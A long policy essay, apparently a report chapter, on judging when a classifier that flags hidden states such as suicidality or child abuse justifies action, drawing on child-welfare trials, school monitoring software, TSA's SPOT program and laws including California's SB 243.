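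B measures how much the response helps, not how bad the state is. A police visit to a suicidal person may change nothing or make things worse. Saltz and Leibowicz heard from people with experience of suicidal crises that emergency intervention can be fraught, especially for minorities at higher risk of police violence. Some people avoid helplines because they fear an involuntary stay in a psychiatric ward. If a response does suicidal people more harm than good, it isn't justified even when the person is certainly suicidal.

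The formula compares a response with doing nothing, but a service can usually choose between several responses. Suppose a banner has a benefit of 10 and a harm of 1, a counselor's call has a benefit of 60 and a harm of 12, and a police visit has 100 for both. The average net benefit is then:

| Probability that the person is suicidal | Banner | Counselor's call | Police visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | −4.8 | −80 |
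| 20% | 1.2 | 2.4 | −60 |
| 60% | 5.6 | 31 | 20 |
| 80% | 7.8 | 46 | 60 |

At a probability of 60%, the police visit is better than doing nothing but worse than the counselor's call. With these numbers, police should go only if the probability is above 69%, so having a counselor available raises the threshold for sending police.

The threshold applies to each person, not to the average of everyone flagged. A program whose flags are right 15% of the time may give a probability of 60% to a few people and 3% to those just above its cutoff. The average is high enough for the banner in the first example, but people just above the cutoff shouldn't get it. To find the right cutoff, a service needs to know the probability at each score.

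### Testing the use of a score in a trial

Even a perfectly calibrated score doesn't reveal B or C. Researchers can measure the overall effect of using a classifier by randomly choosing which cases' scores staff can see, then comparing what happens to the people in the two groups. The groups will be alike on average, including in the share of people in the target state, so a difference too large to be chance must come from showing staff the scores.

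Comparing outcomes between the two groups doesn't require anyone to decide which individuals were really in danger. If hospitals fail to recognize half of all injuries from abuse, they will miss about half in each group. That makes an effect harder to detect but doesn't favor either group, as long as the score doesn't change how anyone records the outcome.

Such a trial can also show that an accurate score is useless. Liu and colleagues mention a trial in which employment caseworkers largely ignored a program's suggestions for helping jobseekers. They also cite a study suggesting that Wisconsin's early warning system for school dropouts had little or no effect on how students did. In a six-year trial at Georgia State University, however, a data-driven advising program raised graduation rates by seven percentage points.

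Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran such a trial in child protection in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. It covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random half of the households, the teams could see a risk score. The tool that produced it was much like Allegheny County's, came from the same developers, and also predicted removal from home within two years. For the other households, the same screen showed no score. Households that were reported again stayed in their original group.

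The teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. Grimon and Mills then searched statewide hospital records for the children. They excluded the first 30 days because an investigation can itself lead to a doctor's visit.

| Hospital visits | Average per child without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High priority (emergency, urgent or trauma) | 0.543 | −13% | 0.11 |
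| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Drug or alcohol use or exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.59 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the score had no effect. None of the six p-values is below the conventional limit of 0.05. For injuries, the 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. All six changes are in the right direction, but they are not six independent confirmations, because a single emergency visit for a broken arm counts in at least two rows.

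Combining the six measures into an index of harm gave a reduction of 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers had not specified this index in advance, and one other way of combining the visits gave a p-value of 0.10. They had, however, listed the hospital outcomes before analyzing them. According to the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register trials, they added the detailed list in September 2022. The trial had ended by then, but they had only just received the codebooks for the hospital data.

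Social workers with access to the score seem to have made better choices about which children to investigate, although they did not investigate more families overall or more of the children with high scores. The children they decided not to investigate went on to have fewer worrying hospital visits than uninvestigated children in the control group, and investigators found injuries on more of the children they did visit. The teams also wrote about siblings, custody and recent changes in the family more often in their notes when they had a score. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarized a family's history and left the team more time to think about the new allegation. It may also have reminded them that the history mattered. Either way, no one could have predicted this result by testing the score's accuracy.

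This is encouraging evidence that the tool made children safer, but it is far from conclusive. Only 170 of the children were Black, so the trial provides little evidence about how the tool affects Black families. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant reduction in health disparities between groups, but the researchers later traced this to a software error. The study is also part of a research program led by the tool's developers. Hospital records are a poor measure of sexual abuse, most of which causes no injury that a doctor would record.

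### Outcomes that the tool can change

The trial detected no effect on removals from home or new reports to the agency. It was too small to support strong conclusions about removals, and neither outcome is a reliable measure of safety, because people who have seen a score can influence both.

In a second trial, described in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) randomized access to a risk score for 4,752 referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who saw the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave more of them services. Fewer children were reported again afterwards.

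The extra placements do not confirm that the scores were right, because the scores caused them. The drop in reports is better evidence but still ambiguous. Children may have been safer, or reports may have fallen because children in foster care no longer live with the parents whom neighbors and teachers used to report. More contact with services could also increase reports, by giving professionals more chances to notice problems.

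Other outcomes have the same problem to different degrees:

| Outcome | How the tool could change it without making anyone safer |
|---|---|
| Substantiation or removal | Staff take a case more seriously after seeing a high score |
| New report | More or fewer people are watching the family |
| Psychiatric hospital admission | A flag leads to an involuntary examination |
| Hospital treatment for injury | An investigation leads to a checkup, or frightened parents avoid the hospital |
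| Death | Hardly at all |

Deaths are the least ambiguous outcome, but they are usually too rare for a trial to measure an effect on them. Suppose one pupil in 10,000 dies by suicide each year and monitoring software prevents a quarter of these deaths. A trial would have to follow about 2.2 million pupils in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 1% of pupils a year need hospital treatment for self-inflicted injuries or poisoning, and the software prevents a quarter of these cases, about 22,000 pupils in each group would be enough. Randomizing whole schools would be more practical but would require more pupils.

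### School monitoring software

Many American schools have bought monitoring software without such trials. In *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, O'Daffer and Bloss (2025) examined the websites of 14 companies that sell it. Twelve companies monitor students around the clock, and ten use AI to flag what students type or look at. Only six say their own staff review the flags. Two offer to respond to a crisis themselves, which can include calling the police. According to UC San Diego's *Study Finds That School-Based Online Surveillance Companies Monitor Students 24/7*, 29% of the companies also give students risk scores, and the companies rarely publish performance figures.

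Most programs look for signs of suicide, self-harm, violence or bullying, and some also flag nudity. An alert usually goes to a counselor or administrator. At night, many districts ask the police to check on the student.

The best public figures on false alarms come from Lawrence, Kansas. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that Gaggle sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be nonissues, including more than 200 from homework. The software flagged one student for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health", and the principal's office called in students from a photography class after a false alert for nudity. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alarms.

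If the officials were right, a little over a third of the alerts deserved attention, which is well above the 9% threshold for a mild response but below the 50% threshold for a severe one. But an alert can deserve attention without anyone being in danger. Officials in Lawrence also say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Even if 60 of the 1,200 alerts were such threats, that would be only 5%, so an alert alone would be a very weak reason to send the police.

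Other districts have published less useful numbers. New Franklin, a Missouri district with about 400 students, has received hundreds of thousands of alerts since 2022 from a free program called Bark, according to The Pitch. That is at least 500 per student, far too many for anyone to follow up properly. The district's technology director prioritizes students who set off alerts more often. This is sensible if the earlier alerts were right, but a student whose slang keeps triggering the program will also get priority.

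In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations. We can't treat these hospitalizations as proof that the flags were correct, because Florida law lets the authorities order an examination before anyone knows how ill the student is. Even a fairly high rate of mistakes might be acceptable if the examinations prevented suicides, but a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center told Lurye that many children remember the examinations as traumatic and unhelpful.

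The worst reported harms come from the response to a flag. In Tennessee in 2023, a 13-year-old girl whose friends had teased her about her tan made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans in a chat on her school account. Gaggle's software flagged it, and police arrested her the same morning. Her parents say that officers strip-searched her and that she spent the night in jail. A court ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Gaggle's chief executive said he wished the school had treated the joke as a teachable moment. Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring schools to tell the police immediately about any threat of mass violence against a school. Such a rule removes the threshold for calling the police, because schools must report a threat whether it is 90% or 0.1% likely to be serious.

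Monitoring can hurt students even when no one is arrested. The Independent's *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance* describes how a district in Washington State accidentally gave reporters almost 3,500 unredacted student documents, some of them about suicide attempts. At least six students may have been outed to school officials after writing about their sexuality or gender. In a 2024 survey reported by The Pitch, 18% of LGBTQ+ students said that monitoring had outed them or someone they knew. The share of students who were outed themselves could be much lower, because a whole class can know about one case. In Durham, North Carolina, the school board stopped using Gaggle after a self-harm alert led to a student being outed at home.

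There are also credible reports of rescues. A counselor in Neosho, Missouri, got an alert that a student had searched for a lethal dose of a medicine. When the parents didn't answer her call, she went to the house and found pills in the kitchen next to a glass of water. NextDraft's *Talking Out of School* quotes a New York Times account of a girl who texted a friend at night that she planned to overdose. The school's head counselor got an alert and passed it to the police. When the girl's mother and an officer reached her, she had already taken about 15 pills, and they rushed her to the hospital.

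Both cases included evidence of danger apart from the message, which makes them much stronger evidence than a count of alerts. They show that B can be very large, but not how often this happens or how many students the software missed. In an essay for Time, researchers who had studied these programs wrote that no study had measured how many at-risk students go unflagged, and that nobody had documented what happens to students after an alert.

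Vendors publish estimates of the benefit of their alerts. GoGuardian (2025) says its product Beacon has kept an estimated 18,623 students from physical harm since March 2020. Like Gaggle's count of lives saved, this estimate requires knowing what the students would have done without an alert.

GoGuardian's better evidence is *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, which compared 65 counties where schools used Beacon with 1,236 others. The two groups had similar youth suicide rates before the pandemic, but the rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties in 2021 and 2022. GoGuardian writes "We analyzed" when describing the study, so its staff probably took part.

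The similar starting point is a strength, but nobody assigned the counties at random. Districts that bought Beacon may have hired counselors at the same time, just as Neosho did other prevention work. Some may have bought it after an unusually bad year, when rates would probably have fallen anyway. The difference is also suspiciously large. If Beacon covered half of the young people in these counties and did nothing for the rest, it would have to prevent about 53% of suicides among those it covered to produce that difference. Few treatments for suicidal patients come close to that. According to its abstract, the study supports only limited conclusions about cause.

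The Independent found no independent study showing that monitoring reduces suicide or violence. It cites a 2023 RAND report that found only "scant evidence" of benefits or risks. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the report, points out that more alerts won't prevent suicides if a school has too few counselors. In the formula, B is close to zero when nobody can help the students whom the software correctly flags.

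### What medical screening has to show

A medical screening program can harm people even when its test correctly detects disease. In the 1980s, Japan began testing babies' urine for neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer. The test found many real tumors, but large studies in Canada and Germany later found that such screening did not reduce deaths, because many of the tumors it detected would have disappeared without treatment. Unnecessary surgery or chemotherapy harmed some babies whose positive results were correct. Japan stopped the program in the early 2000s.

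*Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease* (Wilson and Jungner, 1968), a report for the World Health Organization, sets out ten criteria that public health agencies still use in modified forms. Only two are about the test, which should be suitable and acceptable to the people who take it. Most of the others concern the condition and what happens after a positive result. There should be an accepted treatment, facilities for diagnosis and treatment, and an agreed policy on whom to treat.

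School monitoring clearly meets the first criterion, that the condition should be an important health problem, but it does badly on several others. Clinicians disagree about which thoughts and behavior count as suicidal, many districts lack counselors, and some parents can't have accepted the software because they don't know it exists.

Similarly, the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that advises American doctors on preventive care, recommends screening only if it is at least moderately certain that the benefits outweigh the harms. In October 2022 it recommended screening adolescents aged 12 to 18 for depression. No trial had directly shown that screening improves their health, but the panel accepted separate evidence that questionnaires detect depression reasonably well and that treatment helps.

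The US Preventive Services Task Force found insufficient evidence to weigh the benefits and harms of screening for suicide risk in children and adolescents without recognized symptoms. This finding is not advice against screening, and it doesn't apply to a patient who already seems suicidal. The American Academy of Pediatrics recommends asking everyone aged 12 and over about suicide risk, partly because waiting for better evidence also has risks.

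Both positions concern questions that a clinician asks openly, in a setting where a young person can get help the same day. The case for software that scans homework and private messages is weaker, because much less is known about its accuracy and a flag may lead to a police officer visiting the young person's home.

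## Who must prove what before deployment

Many American schools bought monitoring software before anyone had measured how many at-risk pupils it misses. The US government had earlier done something similar at airports, using trained observers instead of software. In 2003 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began testing Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), a program meant to find people who intended to do harm.

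Officers worked in pairs and usually watched each passenger waiting at a checkpoint for less than 30 seconds. They added up points for 94 behavioral indicators of stress, fear or deception. A passenger with enough points was searched and asked casual questions. If the points kept rising, or the search turned up something like a false passport, the officers called the police.

### An airport program that ran ahead of its evidence

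The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined SPOT three times. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2010) found that TSA had sent officers to airports nationwide before checking whether the indicators worked. TSA had set the points by professional judgment. The agency cited the psychologist Paul Ekman's research on emotions to support several indicators, but Ekman told the auditors that nobody had done credible research on whether the points system could work in an airport.

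TSA gave two reasons for deploying SPOT, its behavior-based screening program, before validating it. It wanted to stop threats that its other security measures might miss, and nobody had rigorously validated a large screening program of this kind. The urgency was understandable so soon after September 11, 2001, but the lack of any earlier validation was a reason to test SPOT first. By 2012, SPOT had about 3,000 officers at 176 airports, and TSA had spent about $900 million on it.

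Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, finished a validation study of the SPOT behavior-detection program in April 2011, more than four years after the program's national rollout began. The study compared 23,265 passengers chosen by SPOT with 71,589 chosen at random. SPOT was between 4 and 52 times more likely than random selection to find a "high-risk" passenger, depending on the outcome measured.

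GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) found these results inconclusive. A passenger counted as high-risk if he had false documents or a serious prohibited or illegal item, or if the police arrested him. These outcomes are proxy labels for an intention to attack, and a drug smuggler may show signs that an attacker doesn't.

The officers who searched the passengers also knew which ones they had picked at random, and may have searched those passengers less carefully. The scoring biased the comparison further, because officers called the police once a passenger reached a certain number of points. Passengers chosen by SPOT began the search with many points, while those chosen at random had few or none. The points that got a passenger selected therefore also made an arrest more likely, and the study counted the arrest as evidence that SPOT had selected well. Most SPOT arrests were for things like outstanding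 warrants and public intoxication.

TSA also collected the data unevenly. It started with 24 airports and added another 18 over seven months later, when it had too few random passengers. As a result, 61% of the random passengers but 33% of the SPOT passengers came from July to September, when different people fly. At one airport, officers picked "random" passengers by calling out whatever number came to mind.

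The study also reported that 14 of 41 indicators were more common among passengers with at least one of the high-risk outcomes. GAO repeated the analysis on the full data and found 18 such indicators, but also 20 that were more common among passengers without a high-risk outcome. Every passenger in these data had already scored enough points for a search, so one who showed a weak indicator needed fewer strong ones. Even a mildly useful indicator could therefore be more common among passengers without a high-risk outcome. GAO considered the data too unreliable to settle whether the indicators were useful.

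Homeland Security defended the program, saying that the study's flaws were too small to overturn its result, that laboratory research on trivial lies doesn't apply to suicide attackers, and that unpublished government research supported SPOT. It also said that SPOT tried to identify people showing fear or stress who should get a closer look, not liars or terrorists.

The objection to the laboratory research is reasonable, but it only means evidence is missing. Redefining the target state as fear makes the program easier to defend but much less useful, because many harmless passengers are afraid of flying or of missing their plane. The redefinition also contradicts TSA's strategic plan, which said behavior detection must be dedicated to finding people who intend to do harm.

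SPOT's record could not settle the dispute. At 49 airports over two years, officers referred about 61,000 passengers for searches, and police arrested 365 of them. The program's database had no category for terrorism among its reasons for arrest. But attackers are so rare that officers in even a good program might never encounter one. If one passenger in 10 million planned an attack, and SPOT really were 52 times better than chance at picking out attackers, only about one referral in 190,000 would be an attacker.

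Security Magazine (2010) reported that at least 16 people later linked to terror plots had passed through American airports without the officers noticing them. This doesn't prove failure either, because the travelers may not have been planning anything on the day they flew.

Because outcomes provided so little evidence, the program's future depended on who had the burden of proof. GAO recommended limiting the program's funding until TSA could produce scientifically valid evidence for the indicators. Homeland Security refused and wanted to keep funding at the same level while it improved the program.

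According to the follow-up notes to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013), Congress held back $25 million of TSA's headquarters budget in 2015 until the agency submitted a report with evidence for the indicators. TSA submitted one that August. It also cut the list of indicators from 94 to 36 and hired a contractor to look for research that supported them.

GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) checked all 178 sources that TSA cited. Of these, 137 were news articles, opinion pieces, presentations and screenshots of medical websites. Only three contained valid evidence for the indicators they were cited to support, which left 28 of the 36 indicators with no valid evidence.

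TSA ended SPOT as a separate program in 2017. Some of the 28 indicators may work, since a lack of evidence doesn't show that they fail. But TSA had been using behavioral indicators for a decade before it compiled these sources, and during that time critics had to discredit the program to stop it.

### A duty, a standard and a judge

A burden of proof has little effect without a standard that the evidence must meet and someone independent to decide whether it does. In 2015, Congress required TSA to produce evidence, and TSA responded with a report. GAO checked whether TSA's sources were original research that followed accepted scientific methods and dealt with the particular indicator, and nearly all of them failed. But GAO can only advise, so its judgment could not end the program.

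The burden of proof can also fall on the people a program flags. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, describe how a testing company used voice recognition to find foreign students in Britain who had someone else take their English exam. The company classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid. The British government lacked the expertise to check these results but started canceling visas. Experts for the two sides later put the method's error rate anywhere from 1% to 30%. About 12,500 people appealed and 3,600 won, only a fraction of them by disproving the accusation.

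When nobody can observe the truth, whoever has the burden of proof will often lose. A student can hardly prove that she sat an exam years ago, and it is even harder for a parent to prove that nobody abused a child, or for a teenager to prove that she isn't suicidal. Requiring flagged people to prove the classifier wrong is therefore close to treating every flag as correct.

### Proof of validity first

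Critics, developers and agencies disagree about how much proof a classifier needs before anyone uses it. Two examples help to compare their positions: a chatbot message that offers a helpline number, which the user can ignore, and a risk score that helps decide whether to remove a child from home.

Raji and colleagues argue that showing a product works should be a minimum requirement for mass deployment. If it doesn't work, it has no benefits to weigh against its harms. They drew on 283 reported failures from 2012 to 2021. Journalists report failures more readily than successes, so the collection doesn't measure how common failures are. AI has also improved greatly since then, but a model can be very capable in general and still not detect a particular hidden state.

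The best reason to put the burden of proof on developers is that they have the data. Epic claimed a C index of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis warning program, which missed two thirds of cases. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the program by the time a 2021 study by outsiders found a C index of 0.63. Outsiders would find it much harder to check a chatbot company's detector, because they can't see the conversations.

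Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) take a stricter view in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They conclude that programs that use machine learning to predict a person's future, and then make decisions about that person based on the prediction, are illegitimate unless their developers can show otherwise. The paper lists seven flaws, such as proxy labels that miss the real goal and the lack of any good way to contest a decision. They looked for these flaws in eight programs, including Allegheny County's screening tool and Facebook's suicide prediction, which can lead to a welfare check, and found at least partial evidence of every flaw in every program.

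The evidence is more uneven than this suggests. For Facebook's program, it was concrete for two flaws and only partial for the other five. Wang and colleagues also picked the eight programs because they were especially consequential, so the results may not apply to less prominent ones. The abstract of the published version, *Against Predictive Optimization* (2024), says that these programs fail "on their own terms" but no longer calls them presumptively illegitimate. Still, the argument about the burden of proof requires only that serious flaws be common and that developers be able to check for them more easily than anyone else.

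This position is too demanding if applied strictly to the helpline message. Showing that the message prevents suicides could take a trial with millions of users, and until it ended the company would have to withhold a phone number that hardly anyone minds seeing. It makes more sense to require only a few days of checks that the program responds to plain statements of suicidal intent and doesn't interrupt a third of all conversations.

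The strict version of the burden of proof is right for decisions to remove a child. The developer should have to show that the score identifies children in serious danger, not just children the agency tends to remove. If the developer can't show this, the score should not decide any removals, even if the reason is that nobody knows which children are in danger.

### Doing better than people

Another view is that a program only has to make fewer mistakes than the people who make the decision now. Nobody has validated most of those people's judgments either. Professionals who evaluate abuse allegations may fail to substantiate about a third of the true ones, and Israeli investigators accepted roughly half of the false reports they read, even when the interviews were good. If a program made fewer mistakes, rejecting it for being imperfect would leave children with worse decisions.

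A predictive model should be compared with what the organization would do without it, which Liu and colleagues call the "bureaucratic counterfactual." They also point out that accuracy varies from place to place, so an agency can't rely on a vendor's figures to know whether a program will outperform its own staff.

Any comparison of the program with caseworkers has to be based on what happens to the children, as in the Colorado trial, because a program scored against caseworkers' own decisions can at best match them.

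The helpline message should usually be compared with a permanent helpline link on every page, not with human judgment, because nobody was reading the conversations before. A permanent link needs no classifier and reaches everyone. A message at the right moment may well work better, since people ignore permanent links. A company could test this by showing each version to randomly chosen users and counting how many contact a helpline.

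A program that recommends removing children from their homes has to do more than outperform caseworkers. Suppose caseworkers would recommend removal for 20 of every 100 safe children they review, and a program would recommend it for 15. The program is better, but 15 is still far too many to act on without a careful hearing. People also make different mistakes from one another, so a lawyer or judge can sometimes correct a caseworker, while a program sold to 50 counties can make the same mistake in all of them.

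A comparison with current practice should also include other ways to spend the money. Liu and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that when resources are very scarce, expanding them usually helps more than targeting them better. A school with one counselor for a thousand pupils might do better to hire a second counselor than to buy software for deciding which pupils the first one sees.

### The cost of waiting

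TSA's appeal to urgency is a version of a more general argument. If a program works, people it could have saved die during every year of testing, so it may be better to deploy it now and monitor the results.

The reasoning behind the action threshold also applies to whole programs. If a helpline message would do 20 times as much good when it works as harm when it doesn't, it is worth showing even if it has only about a 5% chance of working. If using a score in removals could do as much harm as good, it should have a better than even chance of working. The families it might harm also have no say in whether it is used.

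Monitoring can replace earlier proof only if it can reveal a failure and someone will act on it. SPOT met neither condition for years. In 2012 TSA listed 40 measures it would need to judge the program. By the following June it had some information on 18 of them and expected to need about three more years before it could report whether the program was effective. Monitoring is also unreliable for decisions to remove children from their homes, because once a child is in foster care, no one can observe whether the child would have been safe at home.

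Testing doesn't always delay deployment. SPOT took about five years to spread from 42 airports to 176. Without slowing that expansion, TSA could have chosen the next airports by lottery and compared them with those still waiting. The comparison would need an outcome measured the same way in both groups, such as false documents found. A school district that installs monitoring software in ten schools a year can run the same kind of test.

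Whoever pays for a program can also set an end date in advance, so that the program stops unless the evidence is available by then. Without an end date, the people who run the program have little reason to hurry and can always ask for more time.

### More proof for harsher responses

The fourth position is that the burden of proof should grow with the severity of the response. Wang and colleagues accept a version of this and would ask more of a program when the consequences are serious, when a government runs it, when people can't avoid it, and when it imposes something on them instead of offering an opportunity. Taking a child from home meets all four conditions, while a helpline message from a private company meets none of them.

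This position handles both cases better than the others do, but it needs two additions. The first is to require proof for each use of a program rather than for the program itself. Schools buy software to alert a counselor, and at night the same alerts go to the police. Evidence that justifies a conversation with the counselor is not enough to justify a police visit, so each harsher use should need its own evidence.

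Doing nothing can also cause severe harm. An agency that wants near certainty before it removes a child will leave some children with people who hurt them. The standard of evidence should therefore rise with the harm a mistaken response would do, not with how grave the subject is. Agencies can reduce that harm by having a judge review each removal within days. A mistaken removal then does less damage than one that lasts a year, so agencies can justifiably act on weaker evidence.

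The developer would have to produce evidence in every case, but the standard and the judge would change with the response. For example:

| Response to a flag | What the developer should show | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Helpline message | It appears after plain statements of intent and rarely elsewhere | The company, if it publishes the results |
| Counselor's call | How many flags are right at this service, and how many people it misses | The school or health service |
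| Police visit | An independent test, and evidence that such visits help more than they harm | A public body that doesn't profit from sales |
| Use of a score in removals | A trial with outcomes that the agency doesn't control | A regulator for the tool, and a judge for each child |

### How existing rules assign the burden

No single law covers all these uses. The main rules differ in who has to produce evidence and in who judges it:

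| Rule | Who must produce evidence | What it must show | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Frye* (US courts) | The side that offers the expert | Scientists in the field generally accept the method | A judge |
| *Daubert* (US courts) | The side that offers the expert | The method is reliable | A judge |
| US medical-device review | The manufacturer, before sale | The device is safe and effective, or equivalent to one already on sale | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
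| EU ban on inferring emotions at work and school | Nobody, because good accuracy doesn't lift the ban | | Lawmakers have already decided |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | The provider, before sale | Suitable accuracy and control of risks | Usually the provider itself |
| California's SB 243 | The chatbot operator | It measures suicidal thoughts with "evidence-based" methods | A court, if someone sues |

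In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a defendant wanted to use a lie detector that inferred a hidden state from blood pressure. The court refused because scientists had not generally accepted the method. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to also consider whether a method has been tested, whether it has passed peer review, and how often it is wrong. Since December 2023, the federal rule on expert testimony has explicitly required the side offering an expert to show that the testimony is more likely than not reliable. Some states follow *Frye*, and others follow *Daubert* or a mixture.

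These rules come close to requiring proof of validity first, but they can fail. Because their first ruling on Summit's syndrome had become a precedent, New Jersey's courts kept admitting testimony about it for 25 years before re-examining the science in *State v. J.L.G.* A judge who asks for a classifier's error rate also has to ask which reference standard was used to calculate it. The rules also apply only in court, so an alert that sends police to a teenager's house at night doesn't have to meet them.

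In medical-device review, what a manufacturer must prove depends on what it says the product is for. American law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease, with exceptions for purposes such as general wellness. A company that sells a program to diagnose depression is therefore subject to FDA regulation. A company that uses the same model to decide when to show a helpline number can argue that the model is only a safety feature.

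Most devices that go through FDA review reach the market as substantially equivalent to an existing one, often without a clinical trial. When the agency's outside advisers discussed generative AI devices for mental health in November 2025, it had not authorized any.

Since February 2025, the European Union has banned AI that infers emotions from biometric data, such as faces and voices, in workplaces and schools. The ban exempts systems used for medical or safety reasons. The law's preamble cites doubts about the scientific basis of such systems, much like those Barrett and colleagues raised about inferring emotions from faces. The ban doesn't cover a program that infers distress from the content of a pupil's messages, although the evidence for that program may be no better.

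Providers of high-risk AI in the EU will have to test their systems, document them and manage their risks before selling them. For most types, the provider will check its own compliance. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026).

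Where no special rule applies, American companies can mostly sell a product before proving that it works. Raji and colleagues point out that the Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims without proving intent to deceive. But the regulator must still prove that the claim is misleading, usually after people have bought the product. This is easier with a specific claim, such as "detects 95% of suicidal students", than with a promise to help keep students safe.

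### When the law requires detection first

California's SB 243 requires companies to detect suicidal thoughts without first requiring them to show that they can, which reverses the usual order. The bill passed 33 to 3 in the Senate and 59 to 1 in the Assembly, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025), and became law in October 2025. CalMatters' *New California law forces chatbots to protect kids’ mental health* (2025) reported that child-safety advocates had preferred a different bill.

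Under SB 243, a companion chatbot may not talk with users unless its operator has a protocol for suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The law also requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but doesn't define the phrase (enacted text, LegiScan).

Clinicians use questionnaires that many published studies have tested, and an operator could cite one of these questionnaires to support its classifier. But those studies tested people's answers to set questions, so they don't show that a program can recognize suicidal thoughts in a conversation about homework or a breakup.

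Reports required by the law will show little about whether detection works. From July 2027, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year and describe their protocols. The reports may contain only the information the law lists, which does not include error rates. An earlier version of the bill required regular outside audits with published summaries, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law has no such requirement.

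The state will publish data from these reports, which could easily mislead people. Suppose two chatbots have similar users, but one operator's program refers 0.5% of them to a crisis service and the other's refers 5%. The second operator may simply have set a lower cutoff, but readers could conclude that it has ten times as many suicidal users or protects them ten times as well.

Detection also affects people who are never in danger. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that operators may have to analyze conversations and keep sensitive mental health information to comply, which could conflict with their privacy obligations.

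Legislators had a reasonable case for acting before the detectors were validated, because the response they required, a helpline referral, is mild and worth making even if the detector is often wrong. The larger risk is that a later law will require a harsher response when the same detectors flag someone. Pressure for such a law is likely after any death that followed an ignored warning, because the public hears about the death but seldom about the false alarms. The shooting in Tumbler Ridge created similar pressure for more referrals to the police.

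SB 243 also lets injured people sue. An operator whose program misses a suicidal user could face a lawsuit, while one whose program shows a helpline number to a novelist writing about suicide risks almost nothing, so operators have good reason to set very low cutoffs. Low cutoffs are fine for a helpline message, but if a legislature later required the same programs to alert parents or the police, operators would need to choose new cutoffs and test them for that purpose.

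California could learn much more at modest cost if it also required operators to audit random samples of flagged and unflagged conversations, with users' consent, and report the error rates.
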